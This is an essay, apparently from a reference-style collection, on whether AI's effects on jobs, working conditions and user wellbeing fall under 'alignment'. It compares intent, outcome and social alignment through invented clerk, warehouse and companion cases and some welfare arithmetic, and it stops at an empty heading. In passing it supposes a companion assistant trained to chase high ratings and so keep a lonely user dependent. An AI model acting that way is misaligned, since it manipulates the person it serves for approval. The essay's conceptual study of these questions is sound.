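# Which effects of AI on work and wellbeing count as alignment problems

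## What alignment means and which effects are in question

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals they should. Researchers first used the term for future machines more capable than people, which might pursue goals nobody intended and resist all attempts to correct them. People have since applied it to chatbots, recommendation algorithms and office software, and some writers now extend it to AI's effects on jobs, working conditions and users' lives. Others think this extension is a mistake. The two sides disagree partly about the facts of AI and the economy, but a good part of their disagreement is about the word "should" and whose goals it refers to.

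Three invented cases illustrate the disagreement. In the clerks case, a firm replaces 40 clerks, who each earn $50,000 a year, with an AI agent that costs $20,000 a year for each job. The clerks find other work at $35,000. The firm saves $1.2 million a year, and the clerks together lose $600,000. The agent does exactly what the firm asks, so it is not misaligned with the firm. Any misalignment is between the firm's interests and the clerks', and it is not obvious that this is a fact about the agent. A spreadsheet that put the same clerks out of work would have done them the same harm, and few people would have called it misaligned.

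In the warehouse case, an AI system sets each worker's pace and shifts. Whether its effects count as an alignment problem seems to depend on what the managers wanted. If they wanted as many parcels per hour as possible and the system achieves that, it serves them but harms the workers, who get sore backs and shifts that change at a day's notice. But if the managers wanted steady output from a workforce that stays, and the system counts only parcels and pushes people until they quit, then it has failed the managers too, and almost anyone would say that something is misaligned.

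In the companion case, a user comes to depend on a chat assistant that he rates highly. His dependence need not harm anyone else. The open questions are whether the assistant is good for him and whether his ratings are enough to decide that.

### One word, several definitions

The concern behind alignment is older than the term. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), by the philosopher Iason Gabriel, cites a 1960 warning from the mathematician Norbert Wiener that people had better be sure the purpose they put into a machine is the one they really desire. The current vocabulary dates from late 2014. On 14 November, the computer scientist Stuart Russell published *Of myths and moonshine*, a comment on the website Edge, which proposed that the field give up the pursuit of pure intelligence for intelligence "provably aligned with human values". The term covered more than superintelligence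 from the start, since Russell added that researchers would have to solve "the value alignment problem" even for fairly unintelligent systems that operate among people.

In another essay for Edge, Russell criticised AI researchers for taking a system's goal as given and working on maximising it. When a machine did something awful, they could then blame the goal instead of the machine. Russell rejected this excuse because nobody accepts it from a person, and proposed that machines learn what people value by watching them. A household robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should learn to help people get what they value, not come to want coffee itself. By January 2017, in slides on the website of the Future of Life Institute (2017), Russell had reduced the idea to three principles: the robot's only objective is to realise human values, it is initially uncertain what those values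 are, and human behaviour is its best evidence of them.

Meanwhile the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation devoted to the dangers of superhuman AI, had adopted the same word with a slightly different meaning. MIRI announced a research programme by two of its researchers, Soares and Fallenstein, in a post of 23 December 2014, *Our new technical research agenda overview*. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". A machine that reliably pursued a vicious goal given to it by its operator would therefore not qualify. Soares and Fallenstein acknowledge in a footnote that "the interests of sentient beings" would be more careful wording, since it would include animals and any sentient machines that might be built.

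Within months, Yudkowsky (2015) gave the broadest definition. *AI alignment*, his entry for the online encyclopedia Arbital, uses the term for the whole question of how to develop advanced machine intelligences such that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". The entry treats "good" as a placeholder for a complicated idea still under debate. It treats Russell's value alignment, the matching of a machine's preferences to human ones, as the primary subproblem of a larger field. Engineers have no separate theory of bridge safety for building bridges that stay up, and Yudkowsky thought that good outcomes should likewise be part of what it means to build an AI.

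Three years later, *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) gave a much narrower definition, under which an AI system A is aligned with an operator H if "A is trying to do what ...". If A goes out to buy apples because it believes H likes them, when H actually prefers oranges, A has made a mistake but is still aligned, because it was trying to get H what H wanted. More knowledge would make A a better assistant, but not a more aligned one. Christiano granted that a broader definition would be defensible, but preferred this one because broader definitions include problems that he thought were less urgent and likely to need different techniques.

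People now call Christiano's notion *intent alignment*. The broader notion, *outcome alignment*, requires that running the system produce good results. The clerks' replacement is intent-aligned by stipulation. Whether it is also outcome-aligned depends partly on the clerks' loss, and the definition doesn't settle how much weight that loss should get. Someone who simply adds up the money will find a net gain of $600,000 a year and call the result good, but someone who gives more weight to losses that fall on people with less money probably won't.

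Gabriel divides value alignment into a technical problem, how to get values into a machine so that it reliably does what it ought to, and a normative problem, which values to put there. On the normative side, Gabriel distinguishes six things with which a system might align: a person's instructions, the intentions behind them, the preferences the person's behaviour reveals, the preferences the person would have if rational and informed, the person's interests or wellbeing, and values, meaning what the system morally ought to do as an individual or a society defines it. These coincide in most everyday tasks, but not in the companion case. The user instructs the assistant to talk, intends it to talk, and reveals by returning each evening that he prefers its company to the alternatives. An assistant aligned with his interests might do something else, since, as Gabriel notes, people can prefer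 things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or giving too much weight to the present.

A commercial product brought the word "alignment" to a wide public. The machine learning researcher David Krueger, in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, traces the change to GPT-3, the language model that preceded ChatGPT. GPT-3 merely continued whatever text it received. To get the French for "apple", a user had to type a list of fruits with their translations and let the model continue it. The model could translate the word, but it had no tendency to follow instructions. Researchers used alignment techniques to supply that tendency, and a problem that most of the field had dismissed became central to it almost overnight. By Krueger's account, "alignment" then came to mean getting language models to do what people want. That differs from getting them to want to do it, because a model can also fail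 through lack of ability.

At least three research programmes use the word "alignment". Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, label them Task Reliability (the system does what its developers or users want), Social Judiciousness (the system, in the setting where people use it, does not create or worsen undesirable social trends) and Takeover Avoidance (a very capable system does not pursue undesirable ends of its own). The three differ over what needs aligning as well as what to align it with. Task Reliability concerns the behaviour of a model, which a researcher can measure in a laboratory. Social Judiciousness concerns a model together with the people and organisations around it, and the clerks case would come up only under this heading. Progress on one can set back another. A model that invents fewer facts is more reliable and spreads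 less misinformation, but it is also more competent, which is not clearly an improvement for someone who fears a takeover. Jha and colleagues date the phrase "AI alignment" to about 2016, in research on takeover. The Arbital entry is dated March 2015, though Yudkowsky revised it in January 2017 and may have changed the wording then.

Recent official and technical usage tends towards the narrow sense of alignment. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) acknowledges that not all current definitions are compatible. It adds that scientists do not know what coherent goals or values, if any, today's systems have, so much current research uses the modest definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended". In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) finds the same tendency in recent definitions from OpenAI and from METR, an organisation that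 evaluates AI systems. Both definitions classify unauthorised or deceptive behaviour as misalignment whether or not it causes harm. Großmann contrasts this with the other sense still in use, in which behaviour counts as misaligned because its results are harmful, and warns that inferring misalignment from bad results alone turns it into a catch-all explanation for failure.

### Safety, ethics and governance

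The term "AI safety" overlaps with "alignment" and has changed meaning more than once. Krueger recounts in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about human extinction adopted it around 2015, partly because it sounded respectable and covered problems such as preventing self-driving car crashes. Some of them then began using "alignment" for the narrower and stranger problem. More recently, a researcher told Krueger, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff". Krueger remarks that the same person might have said the opposite five years earlier.

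Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, defend the simplest definition of "safety": a project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms caused by AI systems. They acknowledge that many in the field speak as though only catastrophes from future systems count, and they regret this. On their account, a project to soften the clerks' loss could be safety research, provided that the loss is a harm and the AI system caused it, but that would not make it alignment research. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) separates safety from alignment more sharply, from the standpoint of engineers who certify aircraft and power plants. In that tradition, safety means the absence of harm to others, including harm that comes from the operator's intent itself. A system that meets its operator's intent has met a requirement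 but has not yet been shown to be safe. For example, a warehouse system can deliver exactly the parcels per hour its managers asked for and injure people in doing so.

AI ethics studies the moral principles that should apply to AI and its consequences for society. AI governance covers the laws, norms and institutions people use to steer AI's development and use. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) ties governance to alignment by distinguishing direct alignment, which is alignment with the operator's goals, from social alignment, which is alignment with the goals of everyone affected. Korinek and Balwit think social alignment will generally need outside intervention.

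The AI Safety Atlas, an online textbook from the French organisation CeSIA, separates alignment from AI's wider effects on society. It defines alignment as harmony between a system's behaviour and the intentions, values and goals of its operators or designers, and states that "AI alignment does not encompass systemic risks and misuses." It places the "societal upheavals" that AI may bring under ethics, and it recommends technical research for alignment and governance for systemic impacts. Under this division, the clerks case clearly falls outside alignment. The warehouse case is harder to classify because its harm comes directly from the system's instructions to each worker, and whether that counts as systemic is open to interpretation.

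### Displacement, job quality and wellbeing

The cases also differ in the kind of effect they involve. *Displacement* is the loss of paid work because AI does the tasks. It includes jobs that employers never offer, so a firm that stops hiring clerks displaces people whom nobody can identify. *Job quality* is what work is like for those who have it: its autonomy, pace, safety, skill requirements, meaning and relationships. Much of the concern about job quality is about *algorithmic management*, the use of software to assign, monitor, rate or discipline workers. *Wellbeing* is how well a person's life goes for that person.

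Philosophers disagree about what wellbeing is. Some hold that only experiences count, such as happiness. Others say that a life goes well when the person's desires are satisfied. According to Gabriel, the most widespread accounts are mixed and include goods that an observer could check, such as health, security, education, autonomy, social relationships and a sense of self-worth. In the companion case, the contented user is doing well if wellbeing is the satisfaction of the desires he actually has, and there may be nothing to put right. But if wellbeing includes autonomy and friendships with other people, he may be doing badly even though he rates the assistant highly.

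There is no reason to expect the same verdict for all these effects. The clerks are third parties, who neither deploy the agent nor interact with it. Their loss follows from the firm's decision to buy, and any other system that did the same work at the same price would have caused the same loss. An engineer probably could not change the agent in a way that left them better off, except by making it worse at the job or having it refuse. The warehouse workers deal with the system all day, though they did not choose it and cannot switch it off. They are harmed by the pace and shifts it sets, which a different objective or a hard limit on speed would quickly change. The companion's user chose the assistant and is the person it serves, so any conflict is between what he wants and what is good for him.

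Developers face a version of this last conflict whenever they train on what users choose. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) reports an emerging consensus that clicks and other revealed preferences are not enough, since a person may click on a link without benefiting from it. It also asks whether developers should consider only the user, or other people's goals and wellbeing too. Someone could reasonably answer "only the user" and hold the companion's developers to a demanding standard of care, while treating what happens to the clerks as outside alignment. Conversely, a person who thinks adults may spend their evenings as they please can still object to a firm that passes costs on to its former staff.

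### What is at issue

In disputes about AI's effects on work and wellbeing, people often conflate three questions that need separate answers: what "alignment" should mean, what researchers should work on, and who is responsible for the effects.

A definition of "alignment" should be judged by its usefulness. Harding and Kirk-Giannini approach "safety" this way, asking which concept it would be best to have. A useful definition of "alignment" picks out problems that belong together. Christiano had no strong view on whether "alignment" should name the problem he cared about. He only wanted some term for it, so that people could distinguish it from the problem of finding out what humans want.

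What to work on depends on how important a problem is and what a given person can usefully do about it. Someone may think that the clerks' loss is not an alignment problem and that it is more urgent than any problem that is. Jha and colleagues make a related objection to calls for the field to prioritize the future of work or gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence over the economy, state and culture step by step as AI replaces them there. In their view, these are policy ideals, which describe outcomes a society might want or fear but do not determine which property of a model a researcher should study. A researcher who fears disempowerment might train assistants to contradict users more, so that fewer people fall into private delusions. Another researcher with the same fear might oppose this because it lets developers override what users believe.

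Responsibility for a harm is also a separate question from alignment. In the clerks case, the firm decided to replace its staff, the developer sold it the means, and the state wrote the rules under which both acted. Each may owe the clerks something, and whether the agent was aligned has little bearing on how much. But the way people define alignment can still distort judgments of responsibility. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that AI builders have been able to abdicate responsibility for safety by equating safety with a system meeting its intent. Großmann warns of the opposite danger, which is judging in hindsight. Negligence law judges an act by what was knowable at the time, and he would similarly judge alignment against a target fixed in advance. Such a rule would not protect a firm that could foresee the clerks' loss to the dollar.

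On whether effects on work and wellbeing belong within alignment, or stand beside it as a problem of the same rank, people who have thought about it hold five main positions:

1. Alignment concerns only what an AI system is trying to do, so that a system which tries to do what its operator wants is aligned, whatever becomes of anyone's job.
2. Alignment includes the costs that the use of a system imposes on people who did not agree to bear them.
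3. AI should preserve the cooperation and the good work through which people come to rely on one another, even where its operators would gain by doing without them.
4. Alignment includes the wellbeing of users, and on the programme of *Positive Alignment* (2026) it extends beyond the avoidance of harm to the active support of human flourishing.
5. Human work keeps companies and governments responsive to people, so that AI which takes over the work may cost people their influence even if every single system obeys its operator.

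## The view that alignment concerns only what an AI system is trying to do

In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, Christiano defines alignment by what an AI is trying to do. He compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who tries as hard as possible to do what an employer, H, wants. The assistant may be slow or badly informed, or may order the wrong paper for the printer, and H can still be right to say that he is on her side. On this definition, researchers would have solved the alignment problem if they could build an AI that stood in the same relation to H.

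Such an assistant can still do a lot of damage by mistake, and Christiano does not count these mistakes against its alignment. It may misread an instruction, fail to foresee a side effect, or foresee one without realising that H would mind. It may even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one.

An assistant who buys apples for an employer, wrongly believing that the employer prefers them to oranges, is aligned under Christiano's definition. Philosophers distinguish two readings of "A is trying to do what H wants". On the *de re* reading, H wants a particular thing, here oranges, and A is trying to get it. On the *de dicto* reading, which Christiano intends, A is trying to do whatever H wants but may be wrong about what that is. An assistant who simply loved buying oranges would bring home the right fruit but would keep buying oranges after H had tired of them, whereas the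 assistant who bought apples would switch to oranges once told that H preferred them.

On Christiano's account, an aligned system decides whether to check with H based on how important it thinks the choice is, how confident it already is, and how annoying it thinks H would find the question. It can misjudge this, interrupting too often or too rarely, and still be aligned.

Christiano left other problems out because he considered them less urgent and because they call for different techniques. He based the first reason on rough numbers. In discussion with readers of the post, he put the chance that AI would be solidly superhuman within about twenty years at more than one in three, and guessed that misalignment would then destroy perhaps a fifth of the value of the future. That is an expected loss of about 0.3% per year over the twenty years. He thought work on how society's values change was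 maybe ten times less cost-effective. He offered no simple argument for this ranking and said that it depended heavily on the facts, so someone with different estimates could reverse it and keep the definition.

Christiano also took back part of the argument. He said that it was bad to use a definition to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have written the sentence about urgency. The point about techniques remains, and it seems to me the better one. A person who knows how to train a system to be helpful has no particular insight into what happens to clerks' wages. But this supports only the modest conclusion that the two problems should have separate names.

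### The three cases under this definition

The clerks case is easy on this view. The agent is aligned as long as it does what the firm asks because the firm asks, and the clerks' loss has no bearing on whether it is aligned.

Under this definition, an aligned system can cause far worse results than this. Boeing fitted its 737 MAX aircraft with a program, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when it seemed to be too high. On two flights, faulty sensors caused the program to push the nose down when it should not have, and the pilots, who had not been properly trained to stop it, could not do so. More than 300 people died. If so simple a program can be said to try to do anything, MCAS was trying to do what its designers wanted, and so was aligned. One can avoid this conclusion by counting the sensors as part of the system, since the system as a whole clearly did not do what anyone wanted. Whether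 a system counts as aligned therefore depends on where one draws its boundary, and people who disagree about a disaster may only be drawing that boundary in different places.

Under Christiano's definition, the warehouse system is aligned if the managers want only parcels. If they also want workers to stay, its alignment depends on why it counts only parcels. It is still aligned if it falsely believes that the managers care only about parcels and would ease the pace on learning otherwise. This is like Christiano's example of an aligned AI that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges because it is mistaken about what they like. The system is not aligned if it would keep up the pace even after learning that people were quitting and that the managers minded.

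An ordinary scheduling program would do neither, because it has no representation of managers. Christiano concedes that alignment becomes hard to talk about in systems of very low capability, and it may make more sense to say that the program's engineers chose a bad target. For a more capable system, the training target does not establish what the system is trying to do. Christiano points out that evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet it would be wrong to say that people are trying to maximise it. A system trained to increase parcels per hour might likewise have come to pursue something else.

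In the case of the companion, it is hard to say who H is. Korinek and Balwit observe that a system's creator, operator and controller may be different entities. If H is the company that runs the companion, and it wants long conversations, then a companion that keeps the user talking every evening is aligned with H. If H is the user, the answer depends on what he wants, which is not obvious even to him.

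Christiano would certainly call the companion misaligned if it had learned to pursue high ratings. He has worried that developers may find it easy to train systems to get users to press a button saying that the AI did well, but hard to train systems that try to do what those users want. The user's good opinion of such a companion would not be evidence that it was aligned, because the companion would be trying to produce that opinion. It would be misaligned on this view whether or not the user was lonely, and whether or not his dependence on it was bad for him.

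### Why aligned AI need not be good for people

People who hold this view need not think the clerks' loss is small. Christiano's outline of the field, *AI alignment landscape*, divides the task of making AI go well into alignment, competence and coping with the impacts of AI. Job loss belongs naturally with the impacts. He thinks most problems outside alignment are fine to work on, but that anyone who considers them important should argue for that separately, because the usual case for alignment does not cover them. By 2021, when he appeared on the podcast AXRP, he was using the more specific term "intent alignment", and he granted there that AI could go badly in other ways.

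Some researchers who accept the narrow definition also defend it as a sensible division of labour. They can study whether a system is trying to hurt its user years in advance, without having to predict what governments will do or how the public will feel. Courts, regulators and legislatures already exist to deal with conflicts between people. These researchers conclude that people with a talent for machine learning should work on what systems are trying to do. This is sound advice as long as the institutions can do their part. It concerns who should look after the clerks and leaves open how much they matter.

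Krueger insists on the narrow sense for almost the opposite reason. He thinks people who believe in alignment expect too much of it. In *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2*, he objects to researchers who treat "solving alignment" as the same thing as preventing an AI catastrophe. Even if they solved it, someone would still have to choose whose intentions or values the systems followed, and competition might influence that choice more than anything people care about. AI could end up aligned with companies that care about profit but not, fundamentally, about people, which is one route to gradual disempowerment. The clerks' agent is a small example of an AI aligned with such a company.

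Krueger has also suggested that the main effect of a moderate improvement in intent alignment might be a large increase in the demand for AI. This matters more to the clerks than anything about superintelligence. No firm would hand 40 jobs to an agent that ignored half its instructions, however cheap it was. An obedient agent at $20,000 a post saves $30,000 on each, and the more reliably it obeys, the more firms will buy one. Other things being equal, progress on alignment in the narrow sense will therefore displace more people. This is a strong reason to use separate words for the agent's obedience and the clerks' welfare, because anyone who used one word for both would have to say that an advance in alignment had made alignment worse.

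Another argument for keeping them apart is that aligned AI systems would be no more benevolent than the people they serve. Giving people AI systems that do what they want is roughly a way of making them richer, and people who become richer mostly spend the money on themselves, their families and their friends. In Bureau of Labor Statistics figures from 2019, a typical American household put about 3% of its spending into gifts and charity. People today are many times richer than their ancestors, and it is not obvious that they give away a larger share. The market would not supply a more benevolent machine either, since few employers want a worker who works for humanity in general. If a firm could buy either an agent that does its clerks' work or one that does it only once satisfied that the clerks will be all right, it would buy the first.

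This seems right as a prediction about what people will buy. Selfish wants may run out once everybody is rich enough, leaving moral aims to direct the rest, but that would come too late for the clerks. A more serious objection is that charitable giving measures generosity to strangers, while the clerks are asking only that the firm not make them worse off, or that it compensate them if it does. Many people who give nothing to charity would go to some trouble to avoid injuring a neighbour. Even a rather selfish operator may want his AI to follow the ordinary rules about harming people, if only to avoid legal trouble.

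### Aimability and goalcraft

*"AI Alignment" is a Dangerously Overloaded Term* proposes replacing the disputed word with two. "Aimability" is the problem of creating AI systems that do what their creator, developer, owner or user intends, whether that is good or bad. "Goalcraft" is the problem of choosing goals for AI systems that lead to the best outcomes. When the author polled people on Twitter about which of these "alignment" meant, they divided about evenly. The author compares the resulting confusion to an imaginary field called "Gud Car Studies", in which mechanical engineers who design engines sit alongside computer scientists who write navigation software. The author thinks that techniques for aiming an AI work much the same whatever the goal, just as a good engine works much the same wherever the driver is going.

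The post's main complaint is that goals are neglected. Almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability, where a researcher can get started quickly, improve a number and publish a paper. Work on goals lacks these attractions, and the subject has no name, so it has had little attention. The author traces this neglect to Yudkowsky's early decision to discourage talk about what the world should be like after superintelligence, because he thought people would waste their time arguing about politics. That may have been wise when hardly anyone was working on the technical problem. But such a rule also puts off political questions such as what a firm owes the clerks it replaces.

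The new terms make the clerks case easy to describe. The firm aimed its agent well, and the open question is whether it aimed at the right thing. The terms are less useful for the companion case. The definition of aimability groups together the creator, the developer, the owner and the user, as if their intentions would normally agree, and the companion case is troubling largely because they may not. A developer who wants to aim an assistant at what its user intends may also find that the user has not decided, whereas an engine designer can leave the destination to the driver, who generally knows it.

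### Whether the older, broader sense should be kept

Some of Christiano's readers replied that he had narrowed a word that was already in use, and the record supports them. The Arbital entry defined alignment broadly, in terms of good outcomes, and Christiano's own *AI alignment topics*, a note for people seeking research funding, had defined it as "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". Christiano answered that definitions had varied from the start, but that nearly all the problems people worked on under the name had been about pointing a system in the right direction. Both sides can be right, because people often defined the word broadly while working mostly on the narrower problem.

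The clerks would not have gained much if the broad sense had been adopted. Its definition covered their interests along with all other human interests, but in practice nobody was offering to pay for research on them. The same funding note limits support to work on existential risk from irreversible effects on society's path, and sets aside AI's "short-term problems".

A better argument for the broad sense is that it reminds AI companies that their duties go beyond getting AI to do what people want. A company that can call its product aligned as soon as customers get what they asked for may stop thinking about everybody else. But this is a guess about how companies behave, and one could as easily guess the reverse. Krueger complains that when developers call a model aligned, they mean only that it seems aligned to them, and that they lack convincing proof even in the narrow sense. A claim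 that a model advances human interests would be even harder to check, so the broad sense might make it easier for a company to avoid scrutiny. Stating a company's duties to displaced workers would be a more effective reminder than broadening the meaning of "alignment". Another worry is that a word covering everything good about AI no longer picks out a field.

The same critics had another objection, which bears on the companion case. If alignment is only a matter of motive, then helping people understand their own values and protecting those values from corruption become matters of competence, and readers will assume they can wait. But a well-meaning AI could still do great harm by offering people pleasures they could not resist, like a stronger form of addiction to video games or social media, or by persuading them with moral arguments that were compelling but wrong. The critics proposed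 that alignment should cover problems that AI makes much worse, because AI researchers are partly responsible for them, and problems that AI did not cause but that may be best solved through its design, because researchers can help with them.

That rule would clearly cover the companion, and probably the warehouse. It would also cover the clerks if AI makes displacement much worse, even if no engineer could help them. Christiano agreed that the corruption of values was a real problem and thought it deserved its own name, since societies had been changing their values in regrettable ways long before AI. This reply does not resolve the critics' complaint about priorities. However, that complaint is about what readers infer from the word "competence", and telling them that some problems of competence are urgent would address it.

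### How much of other people's good is in what the operator wants

The weakest part of the narrow definition is the phrase "what H wants". Christiano himself says that this phrase is even more problematic than "trying", and that clarifying it is part of the alignment problem. He later explained that he had in mind some idealised version of a person's wants, which is hard to define, and not just what the person wants at the moment. If a friend tries to help someone get what she wants but overlooks a fact that would have completely changed her mind, it is natural to say that he was mistaken about what she wanted.

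If we idealise a person's wants even a little, they begin to include other people's interests. A manager who asks for more parcels an hour does not usually want workers to injure their backs. If a human deputy increased the output but caused such injuries, the manager might well say that this was not what he meant. So a system that is trying to do what the manager wants has some reason to avoid the injuries, or at least to mention the risk.

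The reason is weaker than it may look in the clerks' case. Since the firm gains twice what the clerks lose, a firm that cared about their dollars as much as its own would still replace them. It would keep them only if it valued each of their dollars at more than two of its own. A decent firm would more probably replace them and make up the $15,000 a year each loses, which would leave it $600,000 better off. An agent that understood its employer to be decent in this way might draw up a severance plan without being asked, but it would not refuse the work.

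It is also unclear how to idealise what a firm wants. We can idealise a person's wants by imagining what she would say if she were better informed or less tired. Doing the same for a company might produce what its chief executive believes is right, or merely a more accurate forecast of profits, and the definition doesn't specify which. Krueger's remark about institutions that do not fundamentally care about people applies most strongly here, because the firm may have no kinder wish than its stated one for the agent to discover.

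Laws can give workers some of the protection that managers' consciences do not. Suppose a legislature limits the pace of warehouse work and the managers want to stay within the law. A system that is trying to do what they want will now slow the work down, even though no engineer has changed its motives. This fits the narrow view well, since those who hold it can say that the way to protect workers is to change what operators want or what they can get away with. But if the legislature repealed the limit, the managers might want the old pace back, and an equally aligned system would restore it.

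Idealisation makes the most difference in the companion case if H is the user himself. On a thin reading of "wants", he wants to talk, and an assistant that talks to him all evening is doing its job. On a richer reading, he may want friends, and an aligned assistant would sometimes send him out to find some. Christiano can accept the richer reading without turning the narrow view into a theory of wellbeing, because the assistant does not need to know what is best for the man. It needs to be trying to find out what he would want and to act on it. Aiming at his good is therefore part of alignment, but an assistant that aims at it and gets it wrong, as the honest assistant does with the oranges, has failed in competence.

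The clerks cannot be helped in the same way, because they are not H. Their interests count as much as the firm, on reflection, wants them to. If the firm has considered their interests and does not care, an agent that puts them out of work without compensation is fully aligned, and any complaint they have is against their employer or the state.

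## The view that alignment includes costs imposed on other people

Under Christiano's definition, the agent that replaced the clerks is not misaligned. Korinek and Balwit agree that it is directly aligned with the firm, but they also ask whether it is socially aligned, which depends on how it affects everyone. They expect developers to treat social alignment as an afterthought, since a developer's main aim is a system that does what the developer wants. Jonker uses "social alignment" for a different idea, about cooperation between people.

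They reached this distinction by asking who "we" refers to in other people's definitions. Russell worries about machines whose objectives are imperfectly aligned "with our own". Brian Christian, who wrote a popular book on alignment, wants models that "do what we want". Neither specifies whether this means all of humanity, a representative group or the person who runs the machine. The AI researcher Evan Hubinger calls an agent aligned if it does nothing "we would judge to be bad", which leaves open how many of us have to agree. A forum post, *AI alignment with humans… but with which humans?* (2022), argues that people are not aligned with one another, so it will be very hard to align a machine with humans in general.

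Korinek and Balwit illustrate the distinction with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network. The model also makes its users more politically polarised. If Mark is dismayed by this, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the model too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, social alignment has failed. The model and the polarisation are the same in both cases. The warehouse case could also be either kind of failure, depending on what the managers wanted. The workers' backs hurt just as much either way, which is a good reason to have a name for the social failure.

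### Externalities and the loss of a job

The two kinds of alignment differ in how they treat externalities, which Korinek and Balwit define as effects on people who have not agreed to them and whom the beneficiary does not compensate. Their examples include surveillance and unfair discrimination against job applicants. Social alignment requires weighing these costs as society would when making a decision, but it does not require eliminating them.

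Korinek and Balwit include job loss among the costs that AI can impose on other people. If AI systems displace workers without generating enough new jobs, demand for labour and wages fall, and inequality grows. Economists call this a pecuniary externality because it reaches people through a market price, in this case the wage. Korinek and Balwit think a system that creates a lot of value but displaces some workers "may well be worth implementing". They suggest that a society that wants a fairly equal distribution of income could tax excessive automation and give the revenue to the people who lose their jobs, but they think a ban would be undesirable. They also see a need for new norms about when AI developers should compensate workers whose jobs their products put at risk.

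The definition fits the other two cases less neatly. The warehouse workers agreed to take the job, and if they knew the pace beforehand, their wage may already compensate them for it. If the system speeds up after they have signed, or nobody told them about the shifts, they bear a burden they did not accept. The companion's user chose the assistant, so his dependence on it is not obviously an externality. It becomes one if the assistant manipulated him, since Korinek and Balwit count people who buy things on false pretexts as victims of an externality. If nobody deceived him, he falls outside their account, even if he is lonely and his life is going badly.

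### Weighing the clerks against the owner

Korinek and Balwit start from an ideal case to work out how much weight a cost deserves. If society had a complete ranking of all the choices an AI system might face, and operated the system itself, social alignment would just be direct alignment with society as the operator. Economists represent such a ranking with a *social welfare function*, which scores every possible outcome. The simplest one adds up everyone's income. By that measure, replacing the clerks is a success, because the firm gains twice what the clerks lose.

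Adding up incomes treats a dollar as worth the same to everybody. A common alternative is to add up utilities, measuring each person's utility by the logarithm of income so that a given percentage change in income matters equally to rich and poor. Suppose that the firm has a single owner whose income rises from $2 million to $3.2 million. His utility rises by ln(3.2/2), or 0.47. Each clerk's falls by ln(50/35), or 0.357, so 40 clerks together lose 14.3. The clerks' loss is about thirty times the owner's gain, so total utility falls even though total income rises.

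Suppose the firm also pays each clerk $15,000 a year, or $600,000 in total. The clerks are back where they started, and the owner still has $2.6 million.

| | Keep the clerks | Replace them | Replace them and pay each $15,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's income | $2.0m | $3.2m | $2.6m |
| Each clerk's income | $50,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |
| Total income | $4.0m | $4.6m | $4.6m |
| Change in summed log utility | 0 | −13.8 | +0.26 |
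| Lowest income of the 41 | $50,000 | $35,000 | $50,000 |

Replacement now scores higher under the logarithmic function too, but only if the transfer is nearly complete. Below about $14,670 per clerk, the clerks' remaining loss still outweighs the owner's gain.

A *maximin* function, which economists associate with the philosopher John Rawls, ranks outcomes only by how well off the worst-off person is. Among these 41 people, replacement without compensation lowers the minimum from $50,000 to $35,000, so it ranks below no replacement. With the $15,000 payment the minimum is unchanged and the two rank equally, and with a payment of $16,000 replacement ranks higher. But if the function covers the whole of society, someone is certainly poorer than a clerk on $35,000. Unless the replacement affects that person, the two outcomes rank equally even if the clerks get no compensation.

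The result under logarithmic utility also depends on who owns the firm. If the $1.2 million went to 1,000 small shareholders with $60,000 each, each would gain 0.0198, for a total of 19.8. That is more than the clerks lose, so replacing them without compensation would be an improvement. The agent would have done the same work for the same price. Nobody could tell which firm it was working for by examining it, and it would be odd to expect its developer to know.

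Another difficulty is that the welfare function by which the replacement is harmful also makes the earlier distribution of income a bad one. Even without AI, taking $600,000 a year from the owner and sharing it among the clerks would raise summed utility by about 10, so a system that maximised this function would start by redistributing the owner's income. One can accept that conclusion or hold that people have some claim to what they already earn, a kind of consideration that Korinek and Balwit warn such welfare functions may leave out. But if the owner has such a claim, the clerks may say they had one to their wages too.

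### Why effects on prices may not count

Economists have a standard reason for treating pecuniary externalities, which are effects on other people through prices, as harmless. *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* (Greenwald and Stiglitz, 1986) sets it out before showing where it fails. A factory that poisons a river harms the fishery downstream directly, and there may be a way to make both better off. A small change in price mainly transfers money from one group to another. Suppose automation elsewhere in town lowers the pay of 1,000 clerks who keep their jobs by $1,000 each. The clerks lose $1 million and their employers save $1 million. People will respond to the new wage, for example by hiring a few more clerks, but if the change is small, these responses have almost no effect on welfare, because the last clerk a firm hired was already worth about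 what it paid him. With complete and competitive markets, no tax could reverse the transfer and leave everybody better off.

If such effects counted against an AI system, they would also count against nearly everything else that succeeds in a market. A new bakery takes customers from the one across the road and forces down the price of its bread. Someone who offers to do a clerk's job for $40,000 has roughly the same effect on the clerk as the agent does. Korinek and Balwit accept this for competition between firms. They call a corporation's AI socially aligned even when it takes market share from a competitor and imposes large losses on it, because society permits competition that benefits consumers and obeys the law. Society also permits firms to replace their staff with software, so anyone who treats the clerks' loss differently from the competitor's needs to give a reason.

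One reason might be that the clerks' labour market is not perfectly competitive. If it were, a clerk worth $50,000 to this firm would be worth about $50,000 to another, and would lose very little by moving. A loss of $15,000 suggests that many firms are replacing clerks at once, or that part of the clerks' value lay in knowing this firm's business, which no other employer will pay for. It may also mean that the clerks took the first job they could find because they had rent to pay.

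### Missing insurance and missing customers

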